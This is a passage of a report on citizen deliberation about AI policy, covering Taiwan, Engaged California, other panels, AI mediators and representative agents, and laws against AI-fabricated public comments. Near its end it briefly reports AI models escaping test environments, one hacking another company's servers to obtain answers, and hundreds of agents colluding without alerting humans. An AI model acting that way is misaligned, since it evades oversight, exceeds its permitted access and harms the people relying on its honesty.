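Taiwan's next opportunity to involve citizens is its Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. The act sets out principles for AI research, use and governance, and leaves most of the detailed rules to ministries. In May the premier, Cho Jung-tai, announced how the government would carry it out (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee*, 2026). Cho will chair a committee that oversees AI policy across the government. The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body, will draft national guidelines for the committee to review. The digital ministry will develop a system for classifying AI risks.

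None of the steps announced in Cho's timetable includes a role for a citizen panel, even though the digital ministry's first conclusion from the 2024 assembly was that the public should help shape AI rules. The act may still allow ministries to hold a panel. They have until January 2028 to write rules for AI in their own areas, which leaves enough time to ask a panel about limits the government has not yet drafted.

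## Governments elsewhere consult citizens on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several other governments, universities and campaign groups have asked citizens about AI, and California says it took Taiwan as its model. The consultations had from 11 to more than 2,700 participants, and some organisers had no power to act on the advice.

| Exercise | Question | Who took part | Main recommendations | Official response |
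|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | How to govern AI | 11 people drawn by lot | An international body and a larger role for citizens | None promised |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | What the EU should do about AI | 60 people drawn by lot | Messages for the EU's leaders | Belgium treated them as input to the EU's five-year plans |
| Engaged California, 2026 | AI's effect on work and the economy | More than 2,700 volunteers, some of whom joined live discussions | Accountability for harm, protection from AI's resource needs, rules for safe use | An order telling agencies to use the findings where practicable |
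| Edinburgh stakeholder assembly, 2026 | Skills, infrastructure, health data and oversight | 99 people, mostly from different sectors | A standing citizens' assembly on AI, among others | None announced with the report |
| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | How to strengthen democracy, with AI as one topic | About 150 people drawn by lot | 23 recommendations on all topics | The European Commission welcomed them |

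### Forerunners in Britain and Belgium

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The guests were mostly governments, AI companies and researchers, so a campaign group called Connected by Data set up a People's Panel on AI alongside the summit. The panel's 11 members, chosen by lot for a broad mix of backgrounds, spent the week at public events around the summit. They then recommended an international body to govern AI, a larger role for citizens in British policy, and support for people whose jobs AI changes. Like Denmark's early panels, a group this small could easily miss a minority view.

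The government had not commissioned the panel and had promised it nothing. In 2026 the Edinburgh assembly was still asking the government to give citizens a permanent role in AI policy, so that recommendation seems to have made little progress.

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and its government brought together a panel of 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss AI. It wanted their views to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years. But negotiators had agreed the main content of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, which left the panel little room to influence the most important rules. The five-year agenda that EU leaders adopted in June 2024 lists AI among the technologies in which Europe should build its own capacity, though governments had plenty of reasons besides the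 panel to want that.

### California follows Taiwan, up to a point

Engaged California is the largest of these exercises. Governor Gavin Newsom announced it in February 2025, and his office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* describes it as modelled on Taiwan's "successful digital democracy efforts". The state's Government Operations Agency and Office of Data and Innovation run it with Carnegie California, the West Coast office of a think tank. Its advisers include Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which supplied the platform for Taiwan's 2024 assembly.

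California's design is closer to vTaiwan than to the assembly run by Taiwan's digital ministry. Anyone in California can answer the opening questions, and a smaller group then discusses the results. The ministry began by texting random phone numbers, so people did not have to hear about the event and seek it out.

California's two-stage plan also lacks the parts of vTaiwan that put pressure on officials and companies. In Taiwan, ministries had seven days to answer questions, and participants in the Uber consultation could question the company in front of an audience.

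### The wildfire pilot

California first tried the method on recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. According to Engaged California's *What we heard*, participants had to be adults and received no pay. The lack of pay probably kept some people away, and survivors still looking for somewhere to live had little time to spare. The Governor of California (2025) reported that nearly 8,000 people still signed up. From mid-March to 16 May, they could comment on ten topics, including housing, emotional well-being and fire prevention.

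According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, the organisers condensed more than 1,300 comments into 19 options, which survivors weighed on a platform called Ethelo. The resulting action plan was based on survivors' five top needs, and its priorities include better infrastructure, communications and financial support.

The number of survivors who shaped the plan is unclear. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* reports 3,977 votes across 19 options, which would mean about 209 voters if everyone voted on every option. The true number is higher if many people skipped options, but it was probably a small share of the 8,000 who signed up.

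Newsom's office later said that the pilot had "led to 19 recommendations for government action". The number matches the 19 options that the organisers had asked survivors to rank, and those ranked near the bottom should hardly count as recommendations. People similarly overstated vTaiwan's record when they began describing its 26 topics as 26 pieces of legislation.

The governor's office also claimed that the ratio of contributions to participants showed how people "invest in the process" when they feel heard. The wildfire pilot doesn't fit this claim very well, because the state invited more than 3,000 affected residents and received just over 2,500 comments, less than one per person invited. A second pilot, which asked state employees how to make government more efficient, did better, with more than 2,500 ideas from about 1,450 people.

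Palisades News' *Fire Survivors Urged to Shape Rebuilding Efforts with Digital Feedback Platform* reports that state officials cited a new mortgage relief fund and expanded mental health resources as responses to the priorities survivors raised in the pilot, and encouraged residents to join the next stage. Survivors needed both measures, but the state would probably have offered something similar after a disaster on this scale without asking anyone.

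### Who answered the questions about AI

On 7 May 2026 the state opened Engaged California to every resident for the first time. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* lists the main questions: how AI had affected people's jobs and workplaces, how they expected it to affect the economy, and what the government should do. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and small-group discussions followed.

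The governor's office had promised that the people in these discussions would be "reflective of the California workforce". The Office of Data and Innovation said it would choose them by lottery from questionnaire respondents who said they were interested. The discussions would be online, with facilitators, and the topics would come from the questionnaire answers.

The state released its report on 13 October. The summary, also called *What we heard*, says that more than 2,700 Californians contributed "through surveys and live discussions". That total covers both stages, and the organisers planned to draw the discussion groups from people who had already answered the survey, so most of the 2,700 probably took part only in the survey.

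The lottery could not make the groups representative of people who had never visited the website. About one Californian in 15,000 took part. Taiwan's assembly had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Matching the workforce made sense for a question about jobs, but the conclusions went well beyond jobs. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) gives the three themes with the most support:

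- holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
- setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

Participants may have cared about these things more than about their own jobs. If so, that supports asking open questions, which let people change the subject. But a group chosen to resemble the workforce would have too few retired people, who have as much at stake as anyone if a data centre opens nearby.

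The themes are also broad enough that few people would object to them. Almost everyone wants companies to answer for the harm they cause. People are more likely to disagree about whether a developer should pay when somebody else misuses its model, and a legislator would have to decide that before writing a liability law.

Individual participants were more specific. One wanted more transparency about data centres, another suggested testing models for bias before release, and a third wanted the state to make AI companies "open up their black box". The third request resembles the demand for platforms to disclose their algorithms, which lost the most support in Taiwan after participants discussed it. Californians who only filled in the questionnaire had no chance to reconsider their views through discussion.

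### Using AI to read the comments

According to Government Technology, the Office of Data and Innovation planned to use a large language model to answer staff's plain-language questions about the comments, such as which themes were emerging, and to help sort and condense the comments for the final report. Staff also had a dashboard that showed which regions and industries were missing from the responses, so they could try to fill the gaps.

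Jarrett Krumrei, who leads the product team, said the approach had helped officials find practical policy ideas in comments that people had not written as proposals. This is useful, but the results depend heavily on how the software and its users interpret each comment. If someone writes that a program scored their work and their manager never looked at it, an analyst could count this as support for banning such programs, for telling employees about them, or for a right to appeal to a human. The commenter may have wanted only one of these, or may have wanted a better manager and no new rule.

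vTaiwan's volunteers ran into a similar difficulty and now ask participants to vote on the summaries. California's main safeguard is openness. It has made the raw data available for independent analysis and treats publishing its code and methods as a principle. In the earlier exercise with state employees, the California Office of Data and Innovation also kept a record of the prompts and model versions it had used.

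An outside researcher could therefore sort a random sample of a few hundred comments by hand and compare the results with the state's to see whether the model had missed or exaggerated a theme. Finding out whether the commenters agreed with the recommendations would require asking them.

Without AI, public comments may go unread. The same office is building tools for the California Environmental Protection Agency, which has a backlog of unexamined public comments. AI can also increase the number of comments by fabricating them, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced a law making clear that comments at local government meetings must come from real people.

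### What the state did with the advice

Jeffery Marino, director of California's Office of Data and Innovation, told Route Fifty that people often feel their comments go "into a black box" (*California's 'digital democracy' initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy*, 2026). He said the way to rebuild trust was to show that the state was listening and using the information.

On 21 May, before the AI exercise had produced any results, Newsom issued an executive order directing departments and agencies to "incorporate, to the extent practicable, the findings". This is more than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI promised before their own consultations. But each agency can decide what is practicable, and the order doesn't bind the legislature, which would have to pass most new limits on AI companies. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can withdraw the order.

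The report's timing made it unlikely to influence legislation quickly. Marino had expected to publish it in September, but it came out in mid-October, two weeks after Newsom signed several AI laws on 30 September. One stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. Another requires them to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. Both would suit people worried about AI at work, and officials could have seen the questionnaire answers from July onwards.

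At least two of the workplace surveillance bills that Newsom signed, AB 1331 and AB 1883, were introduced before the questionnaire opened in May, though legislators can rewrite a bill after introducing it. California numbers its bills in order of introduction, and both have lower numbers than AB 2103, which was introduced on 18 February 2026. The president of the state's labour federation said at the signing that workers across California had demanded such rules, and organised labour probably influenced them much more than the questionnaire did.

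In November the Government Operations Agency published recommendations on the safety of powerful AI models. They would let the state set minimum standards for AI companies, require independent testing at every stage of development, and order a dangerous system shut down in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

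Independent testing and accountability fit the themes in October's report, which the same agency had helped produce five weeks earlier. But the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services as the people the agency consulted. It cites recent events as the reason for acting, including dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments. The experts and the incidents are enough to explain the proposals, and a questionnaire about work was unlikely to produce advice on shutting down a model.

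### A law about listening

The clearest change so far is a law establishing the Engaged California programme within the Office of Data and Innovation. The law received its chapter number on 19 September and takes effect in January 2027, according to CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026). Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, wanted the programme to survive a change of governor. The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 79 votes to 0, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026).

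The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2103* (2026) records no formal opposition to an earlier version of the bill. Supporters included Project Liberty, which told legislators it had experience building technology for similar programmes. Project Liberty's sister institute already advises Engaged California. The final law at least prevents outside organisations that fund the programme from choosing topics or taking part in the deliberations.

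The law's most useful provision requires the office to report to the legislature each year on how it found participants, how many there were, what they recommended, and whether each recommendation needs a new law or more money. The office must also say whether the state carried out recommendations from earlier years and, if so, whether they helped. The OECD had no data on implementation for most of the panels in its 2020 report.

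However, the office will be judging its own programme, and the law doesn't require agencies to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. It also doesn't require random selection. The office only has to seek a diverse group of participants, including people from all economic segments of the community, so a future exercise could legally rely entirely on volunteers.

The leaders of either house of the legislature, or the secretary of the Government Operations Agency, can choose a topic on which the state could reasonably act. Legislators can therefore consult the public before they draft a bill, which would avoid the timing problem of 2026. But the legislature can decline to fund the programme, which can then run a deliberation only if another state body pays or the governor has declared an emergency.

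### Washington, Edinburgh and Brussels

The city government of Washington, D.C., has used Deliberation.io, an online discussion tool developed by researchers at MIT and Stanford, to ask residents how it should use AI. This question is narrower than California's, and a city can do more with the answers because it can change its own purchasing and staff rules without regulating any company. But an open online discussion, like vTaiwan, is better for collecting concerns than for measuring how many residents share them.

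Ninety-nine people met in Edinburgh for one day in spring 2026. They came from central and local government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* correctly calls the event a stakeholder assembly, though someone skimming the headline could think a citizens' assembly had already met.

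The participants made their most concrete recommendations on health. Private companies would get access to data from Scotland's health service only if they met a legal test of public benefit, based on benefits to society, commerce and science. Participants also wanted the UK government to clarify who is legally responsible when a clinical decision made with AI harms a patient. New commercial data centres in Scotland would have to set up a trust that shared some of the benefits with local people.

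People who know a sector well can produce such detailed proposals in a day, but they may also ask for what benefits them. The report calls for the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts, to get long-term funding that matches its status as critical infrastructure. It also recommends sustained public investment in AI skills, which universities would help to teach. That doesn't make either proposal wrong, but a government could reasonably ask whether 99 randomly chosen Scots would have ranked them so high.

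The report avoids this problem in its main request to the UK government, which is for a permanent, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society, with members chosen by random sampling. As evidence of demand, the university cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The survey is evidence of dissatisfaction, but it doesn't show that a panel of strangers would make those people feel they had more input. The experiment in Ireland suggests the effect would be modest and would depend on the government following the advice.

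The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience had a much better claim to represent the public, because its roughly 150 members were drawn at random from all 27 EU countries. They finished three months of work on 22 November 2026 and handed 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology policy. The Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI among the main topics, along with safe social media and technological independence.

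The panel had to divide its time between AI and about nine other subjects, from citizenship education to preparing for crises. It made 23 recommendations, an average of two or three per subject. Some of the recommendations on other subjects, such as the integrity of information, may well affect AI systems too. The panel could tell the Commission what worries Europeans about AI and democracy, but it had much less time to work through the details of a rule than a panel devoted to AI would have. The Commission received the recommendations less than two weeks before December, so a considered reply could not be expected by the start of that month.

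### Ordinary consultations

Most governments that ask the public about AI hold an open consultation instead of convening a panel. The 2025 study *Lost in Translation* examined three such consultations. The United States asked in 2024 about AI models that anyone can download and run, Colombia asked about a plan for adopting AI ethically, and Australia published a discussion paper on responsible AI in 2023.

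| Country | Responses | Largest group of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510, of which 447 were public | Individuals, 36% of the public responses |
| United States | 326 | Individuals, 74% |
| Colombia | 73 | Academics, 58% |

That is about one response for every million Americans and one for every 50,000 Australians. Engaged California reached a larger, though still small, share of its population than either. Australia also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and several round tables, but the researchers could not verify who attended these live events.

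The study attributes the low numbers partly to the governments, which did little to advertise the consultations or help people who knew nothing about AI to respond. The Colombian form asked for respondents' ethnicity, sex and disability status, which would have helped officials see who was missing. Nearly 80% of respondents described themselves as experts in education, research or innovation.

The researchers' harshest finding is that officials did not appear responsive to the comments and were "unwilling and unable to create a feedback loop." The researchers had chosen these countries partly because all three published the comments they received, which Canada, for example, does not do, for privacy reasons. Governments that are less open about their consultations may do worse.

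The verdict may be a little too severe, because a government can do what respondents want without telling them. Anonymous respondents in the United States argued strongly for open AI systems, and in July 2024 the agency that had consulted them recommended against restricting such models for the time being. Many companies and researchers wanted the same thing, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the anonymous comments mattered. Australia published an interim response in January 2024 that summarised the submissions and set out its next steps. A summary shows people that somebody has read their comments, but not which arguments changed a decision.

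### Which advice got an answer

In the exercises that drew a specific reply, the government had asked the question itself and could respond with powers and money it already had. California could point fire survivors to a mortgage fund, and its Office of Data and Innovation says that state employees' ideas are informing a fellowship programme and a public website on the government's results. Neither reply required a new law or a dispute with an industry. The People's Panel and the Edinburgh assembly sent their advice to governments that had not organised the discussions and had no obvious official to answer them.

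Careful selection of participants seems to have mattered much less. The British and Belgian panels used random selection and led to few known changes, while California's fire survivors signed themselves up and received a list of measures. There are too few cases to be sure, but the pattern resembles the one in Spain, where councils favoured proposals that were cheap and that officials already liked. This is awkward for supporters of mini-publics, because random selection makes the advice a better guide to what the public thinks but doesn't appear to get a fuller answer from officials.

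A prior commitment probably helps, although California's has not yet led to a detailed response on AI. The office's first annual report under the new law should be due in February 2027, but it may not cover an exercise held before the law took effect. Even a full report could mainly list measures the state had already planned. Officials would reveal more by listing the recommendations they rejected and explaining why. OpenAI did this after its 2025 survey, but California's agencies are not required to.

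## AI systems as mediators and representatives in public deliberation

Citizen panels are small, slow and expensive, and people who aren't on one can only read about it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a trilemma named by James Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll. Organisers want many people to take part, equal influence for each of them, and careful thought, but they can rarely have all three. Elections achieve the first two, and Deliberative Polls achieve the last two. To show how slow the process can be, the paper cites the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years to revise through repeated public consultation.

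AI already does some of the organisers' work. Software allocated speaking turns in Taiwan's 2024 assembly, and California planned to use a language model to help sort the comments sent to Engaged California. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has since built and tested two more ambitious kinds of system. An AI mediator writes a statement for the group to endorse, and an AI representative argues on behalf of someone who is absent.

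### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants worked in groups of about five but never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

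1. Everyone privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings, giving everyone equal weight, and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
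5. Members rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the most popular one.
6. The models use the critiques to write revised statements, and members rank those too.

The software combines the rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. Suppose two members rank the drafts A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and the fifth ranks them C, A, B. Draft C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one member ranked it first. The rule tends to favour compromises, and near-identical drafts can't split the vote.

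The fairness of the count depends on how well the model predicts each participant's vote. The 2026 paper warns that the model may misinterpret people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. It suggests showing participants their predicted votes so that they can correct them. In 2024 the small, specially trained model seemed to outperform Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, so organisers who simply ask a chatbot to find common ground may get worse results.

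### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This modest win over amateurs is weak evidence of how the machine would do against a professional facilitator. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while people took several minutes.

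The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate set of 155 judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but did not rate them significantly differently on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

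Groups were less divided after AI mediation. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. The human mediators seem to have had a similar effect when their statements won, so the cause may be mediation itself rather than anything specific to AI.

People with minority opinions made up 29% of members on average, and the researchers estimate that their views had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But members' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

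The researchers then tried the machine with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, had chosen to match the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of prisoners, and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. They called the event a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert witnesses or fact-finding, and participants couldn't talk to one another. Ovadya and colleagues describe the machine's method as "a very controlled form of deliberation".

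Some philosophers object to the aim as well as the format. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2025), Reber says most such platforms offer improved surveys rather than deliberation, and calls the result an "engineers' democracy". Tessler and his co-authors reply that a group can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The objection is strong if the machine replaces an assembly, but weaker if a facilitator uses it to produce drafts that members argue over and rewrite.

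### From five people to a thousand

The researchers did not test groups of more than five, although they present scale as one of the machine's main advantages. Tessler and colleagues admit in their 2026 paper that software designed to win a large group's approval might produce bland statements. People would also struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included views that nobody had expressed.

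The paper proposes to solve this by dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. People could at least check the statement from their own table. But this design could lose minority views. If 100 of the 1,000 people share an objection and one of them sits at each table, every table could leave it out as a lone view, and the next level would have no trace of an objection held by a tenth of the participants.

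### Agents that speak for citizens

AI mediators save organisers time, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper by Low, Duys and colleagues, makes this point and proposes AI representatives, which a person could brief once and then leave to take part on their behalf.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the idea so far on AI policy. The researchers argue that agents could let people contribute to more discussions than they have time for, including technical ones and those that depend on confidential information. They recruited Americans from an online research platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Of the 814 who finished, they excluded 68 for failing an attention check, leaving 746.

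Participants divided a budget among four priorities for AI safety. For deepfakes, for example, the options were better detection tools, public education, penalties for posting them, and a right to have them removed. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different kind of AI problem, and rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10.

| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction |
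|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person discussed the budget with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| AI representative | An agent interviewed the person, then spoke for them in a discussion among agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the budget without any discussion | 6.1 |

In all three processes, an AI "policy writer" produced the final budget. People liked speaking for themselves best, having a representative second, and leaving everything to one model least.

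In the paper's headline result, representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from one of three measures of satisfaction, a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. For the other two, the published effect sizes give about 58% for participants' final comparison of all three processes and about 40% for the ratings they gave along the way. The fairness result is stronger, because participants rated direct discussion only slightly fairer than being represented, and the difference could be due to chance.

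Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but even they tended to prefer taking part themselves. Some comments suggest why. One person felt a lack of agency, and another wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when they took part themselves.

### How agents gained influence

Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran simulations in which AI agents represented invented people. In the first 1,000 discussions, the agents wrote rules for "swarms", large groups of AI agents that work together. The agents always agreed at the earliest opportunity, and 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kinds of action. Such easy agreement is a poor test of representation, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

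They then ran 5,947 discussions, randomly varying the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying model. To measure influence, they compared the group's budget with the one the persona wanted. If a persona wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the persona's preferences as numbers, and when they spoke later in each round. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence, and those running on a model from the French company Mistral had the least. Telling agents to use logical arguments instead of personal stories and emotional appeals made no significant difference. That raises doubts about whether the method rewards good reasons, as it is supposed to,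 although agents told to argue logically don't necessarily argue well.

In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's models, each extra ten words in an agent's target length brought the final budget 0.36 points closer to its persona's wishes, and each step down the ten-point cooperation scale brought it 0.34 points closer. If the two effects add together, an agent with the longest target and the least cooperative instructions would gain about 6.5 points over one with the shortest target and the most cooperative instructions. By comparison, a group's budget was on average only 6.2 points closer to the wishes of the people represented in it than to those of people represented in other groups. How people instruct their agents could therefore matter about as much as whether they have an agent in the discussion.

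Organisers could limit the length of messages and rotate the speaking order. Stubbornness in agents is harder to control, and people may want it. In the study, participants with less cooperative agents were more favourable to being represented, relative to speaking for themselves. If everyone chose a stubborn agent, nobody would gain an advantage and compromise might be harder to reach. Of the participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

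### What the participants' ratings leave out

Participants' satisfaction doesn't show that their judgement improved, and the study didn't test whether they learned anything or whether the budgets were any good. People changed their own allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after being represented, but some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since few people would divide 100% four ways and give exactly the same answer a little later. If a citizen's agent does the deliberating, the citizen has less opportunity to change their mind, which is much of the point of a panel.

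"Direct discussion" also meant one person talking with AI agents. No participant talked to another person, so the 68% doesn't measure how close being represented by an agent comes to taking part in a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked people to compare being represented with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but participants had to imagine the human discussion. An experiment that put five people in one discussion and their five agents in another would be a much better test.

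The ratings also don't measure whether people who didn't take part would accept the result. Tessler and colleagues note that some people distrust decisions made by algorithms even when the results are better. A government might find it harder to defend a rule written by citizens' agents than one written by citizens, but neither the DeepMind studies nor the Irish experiment on citizens' assemblies tested this.

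### When the developer supplies the mediator

The agents paper lists a Google DeepMind affiliation for all eight authors, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash played every AI role in the experiment with human participants. It interviewed them, represented them and wrote the budgets. Some of the priorities would cost Google money, such as higher taxes on AI companies or making developers pay when somebody uses their AI in a cyberattack. This is a conflict of interest, even if nobody intended to influence the results.

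The paper gives no evidence that Gemini favoured Google, but its design couldn't have ruled this out. The simulations used different models to represent people but always the same Gemini model to write the policy. The 2024 study checked for slanted statements on subjects such as prisons and Brexit, where Google has much less at stake.

Participants would find it hard to notice a small bias. If the policy writer consistently gave developer liability two percentage points too little, each budget would still look like a reasonable compromise. Organisers could check for this by giving the same discussions to policy writers from several competing companies and comparing the budgets. That might miss a bias the companies share, since none of them wants higher taxes, so the comparison should also include human writers.

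### Fabricated comments and California's SB 1159

People can also use AI to invent members of the public. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality authority received more than 20,000 emails opposing a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. Items before its board usually attracted fewer than half a dozen comments. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill prompted partly by the episode, cites a Los Angeles Times investigation which found that a consultant had used an AI-powered campaign platform to send the emails. The board dropped the plan, and people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision.

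When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency, so it is unclear how many of the 20,000 emails were forged and how many came from people who had agreed to let the platform write for them. Officials could reasonably ignore the forgeries, but a real person's opinion still counts even if AI wrote the email.

Senator Christopher Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, ended up making the same distinction. The legislature passed it with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the people entitled to take part under seven state laws on matters such as public meetings, access to records and new regulations. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.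 People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation".

Two campaign groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They asked how officials would tell which comments came from AI without questioning the people who sent them, and feared that agencies might dismiss genuine comments or requests for records. The law lets agencies use detection tools that an earlier act requires AI developers to provide, but the committee describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, so they may not work on emails. The committee also admitted that the bill's effect was unclear, because no agency was treating AI systems as people. The ban on impersonation is probably more useful, since investigators can ask the supposed sender whether they sent the comment.

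SB 1159 could also restrict AI representatives. The law protects AI-assisted participation only at roughly the volume a person could manage alone, whereas Anthis and colleagues want agents to let people join far more discussions than that. An agent that commented on every proposed regulation in California might well exceed the limit, even if its owner agreed with everything it said. A government could still organise its own discussion among agents and decide how much weight to give the result.

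Citizens' assemblies have some protection against fake participants because organisers choose whom to invite, and invented people would not receive an invitation. Open online consultations are much more exposed, particularly if officials treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion.

### Safeguards for AI in public consultations

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, proposes safeguards for governments that use these tools. The Carnegie Endowment, whose California office helps run Engaged California, published the article in May. Weinberg is enthusiastic about the technology but thinks most public bodies lack the staff and rules to supervise it.

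His most practical proposal is to send AI summaries back to participants for correction before decision-makers see them. Participants should also be able to find out how the software categorised their comments, and to complain if it misrepresented them. A vote on the summary, as in vTaiwan, might not reveal that a minority's concern was left out, because most participants would see nothing wrong.

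Weinberg wants independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve unusual and dissenting views as well as human summaries do, and says governments should not use a tool that fails. He gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which raise its effects on a particular immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could group those 200 under "community impact" and leave out the specific concern. Testers could check for this by adding a known number of comments about an unusual problem to a practice set and seeing whether the summary mentions it.

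Other proposals concern who controls the technology. Weinberg calls for international certification, like the standards for election technology, and for audits before a government renews a supplier's contract. He also wants public money for open-source platforms, so that governments depend less on private companies. This would only partly solve the conflict of interest in discussions about AI rules, because a public platform that uses a company's model to summarise comments still relies on that company to report criticism of itself fairly.

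## Proposals for citizens to set the pace of frontier AI, 2026

In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global citizens' assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that such an assembly could slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The assembly would have to represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Unlike Taiwan's 2024 assembly, which advised a single government, it would have to influence competing companies and states.

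The idea was already a few years old. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, wanted assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global one. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, thought a global assembly could bring public voices into a debate that had included very few. One Project's *How to Make AI* also proposes a Global AI Assembly, as part of a plan to give the public ownership stakes in powerful AI companies. By September 2026, though, the heads of the leading companies were themselves calling for a slower pace.

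### The calls to slow down

In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,300 signatures by the time Landemore and Tang wrote. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in a speech transcript on SayIt (2026). Pacing here means limiting how fast AI systems improve, especially when AI does the work of improving them.

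The concern was partly about events that had already happened. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) describes a model that escaped its test environment at OpenAI and hacked into another AI company's servers to find the answers. Hundreds of AI agents colluded, and none tried to alert a human.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for models to improve more slowly and promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company's systems. He also mentioned "democratic coordination" on safety limits. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

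Both companies have since given evaluators access. Anthropic announced in October that six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had such access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November. Each company can redact some confidential information from the evaluators' reports. The promises covered access but did not limit how fast the companies could develop AI.

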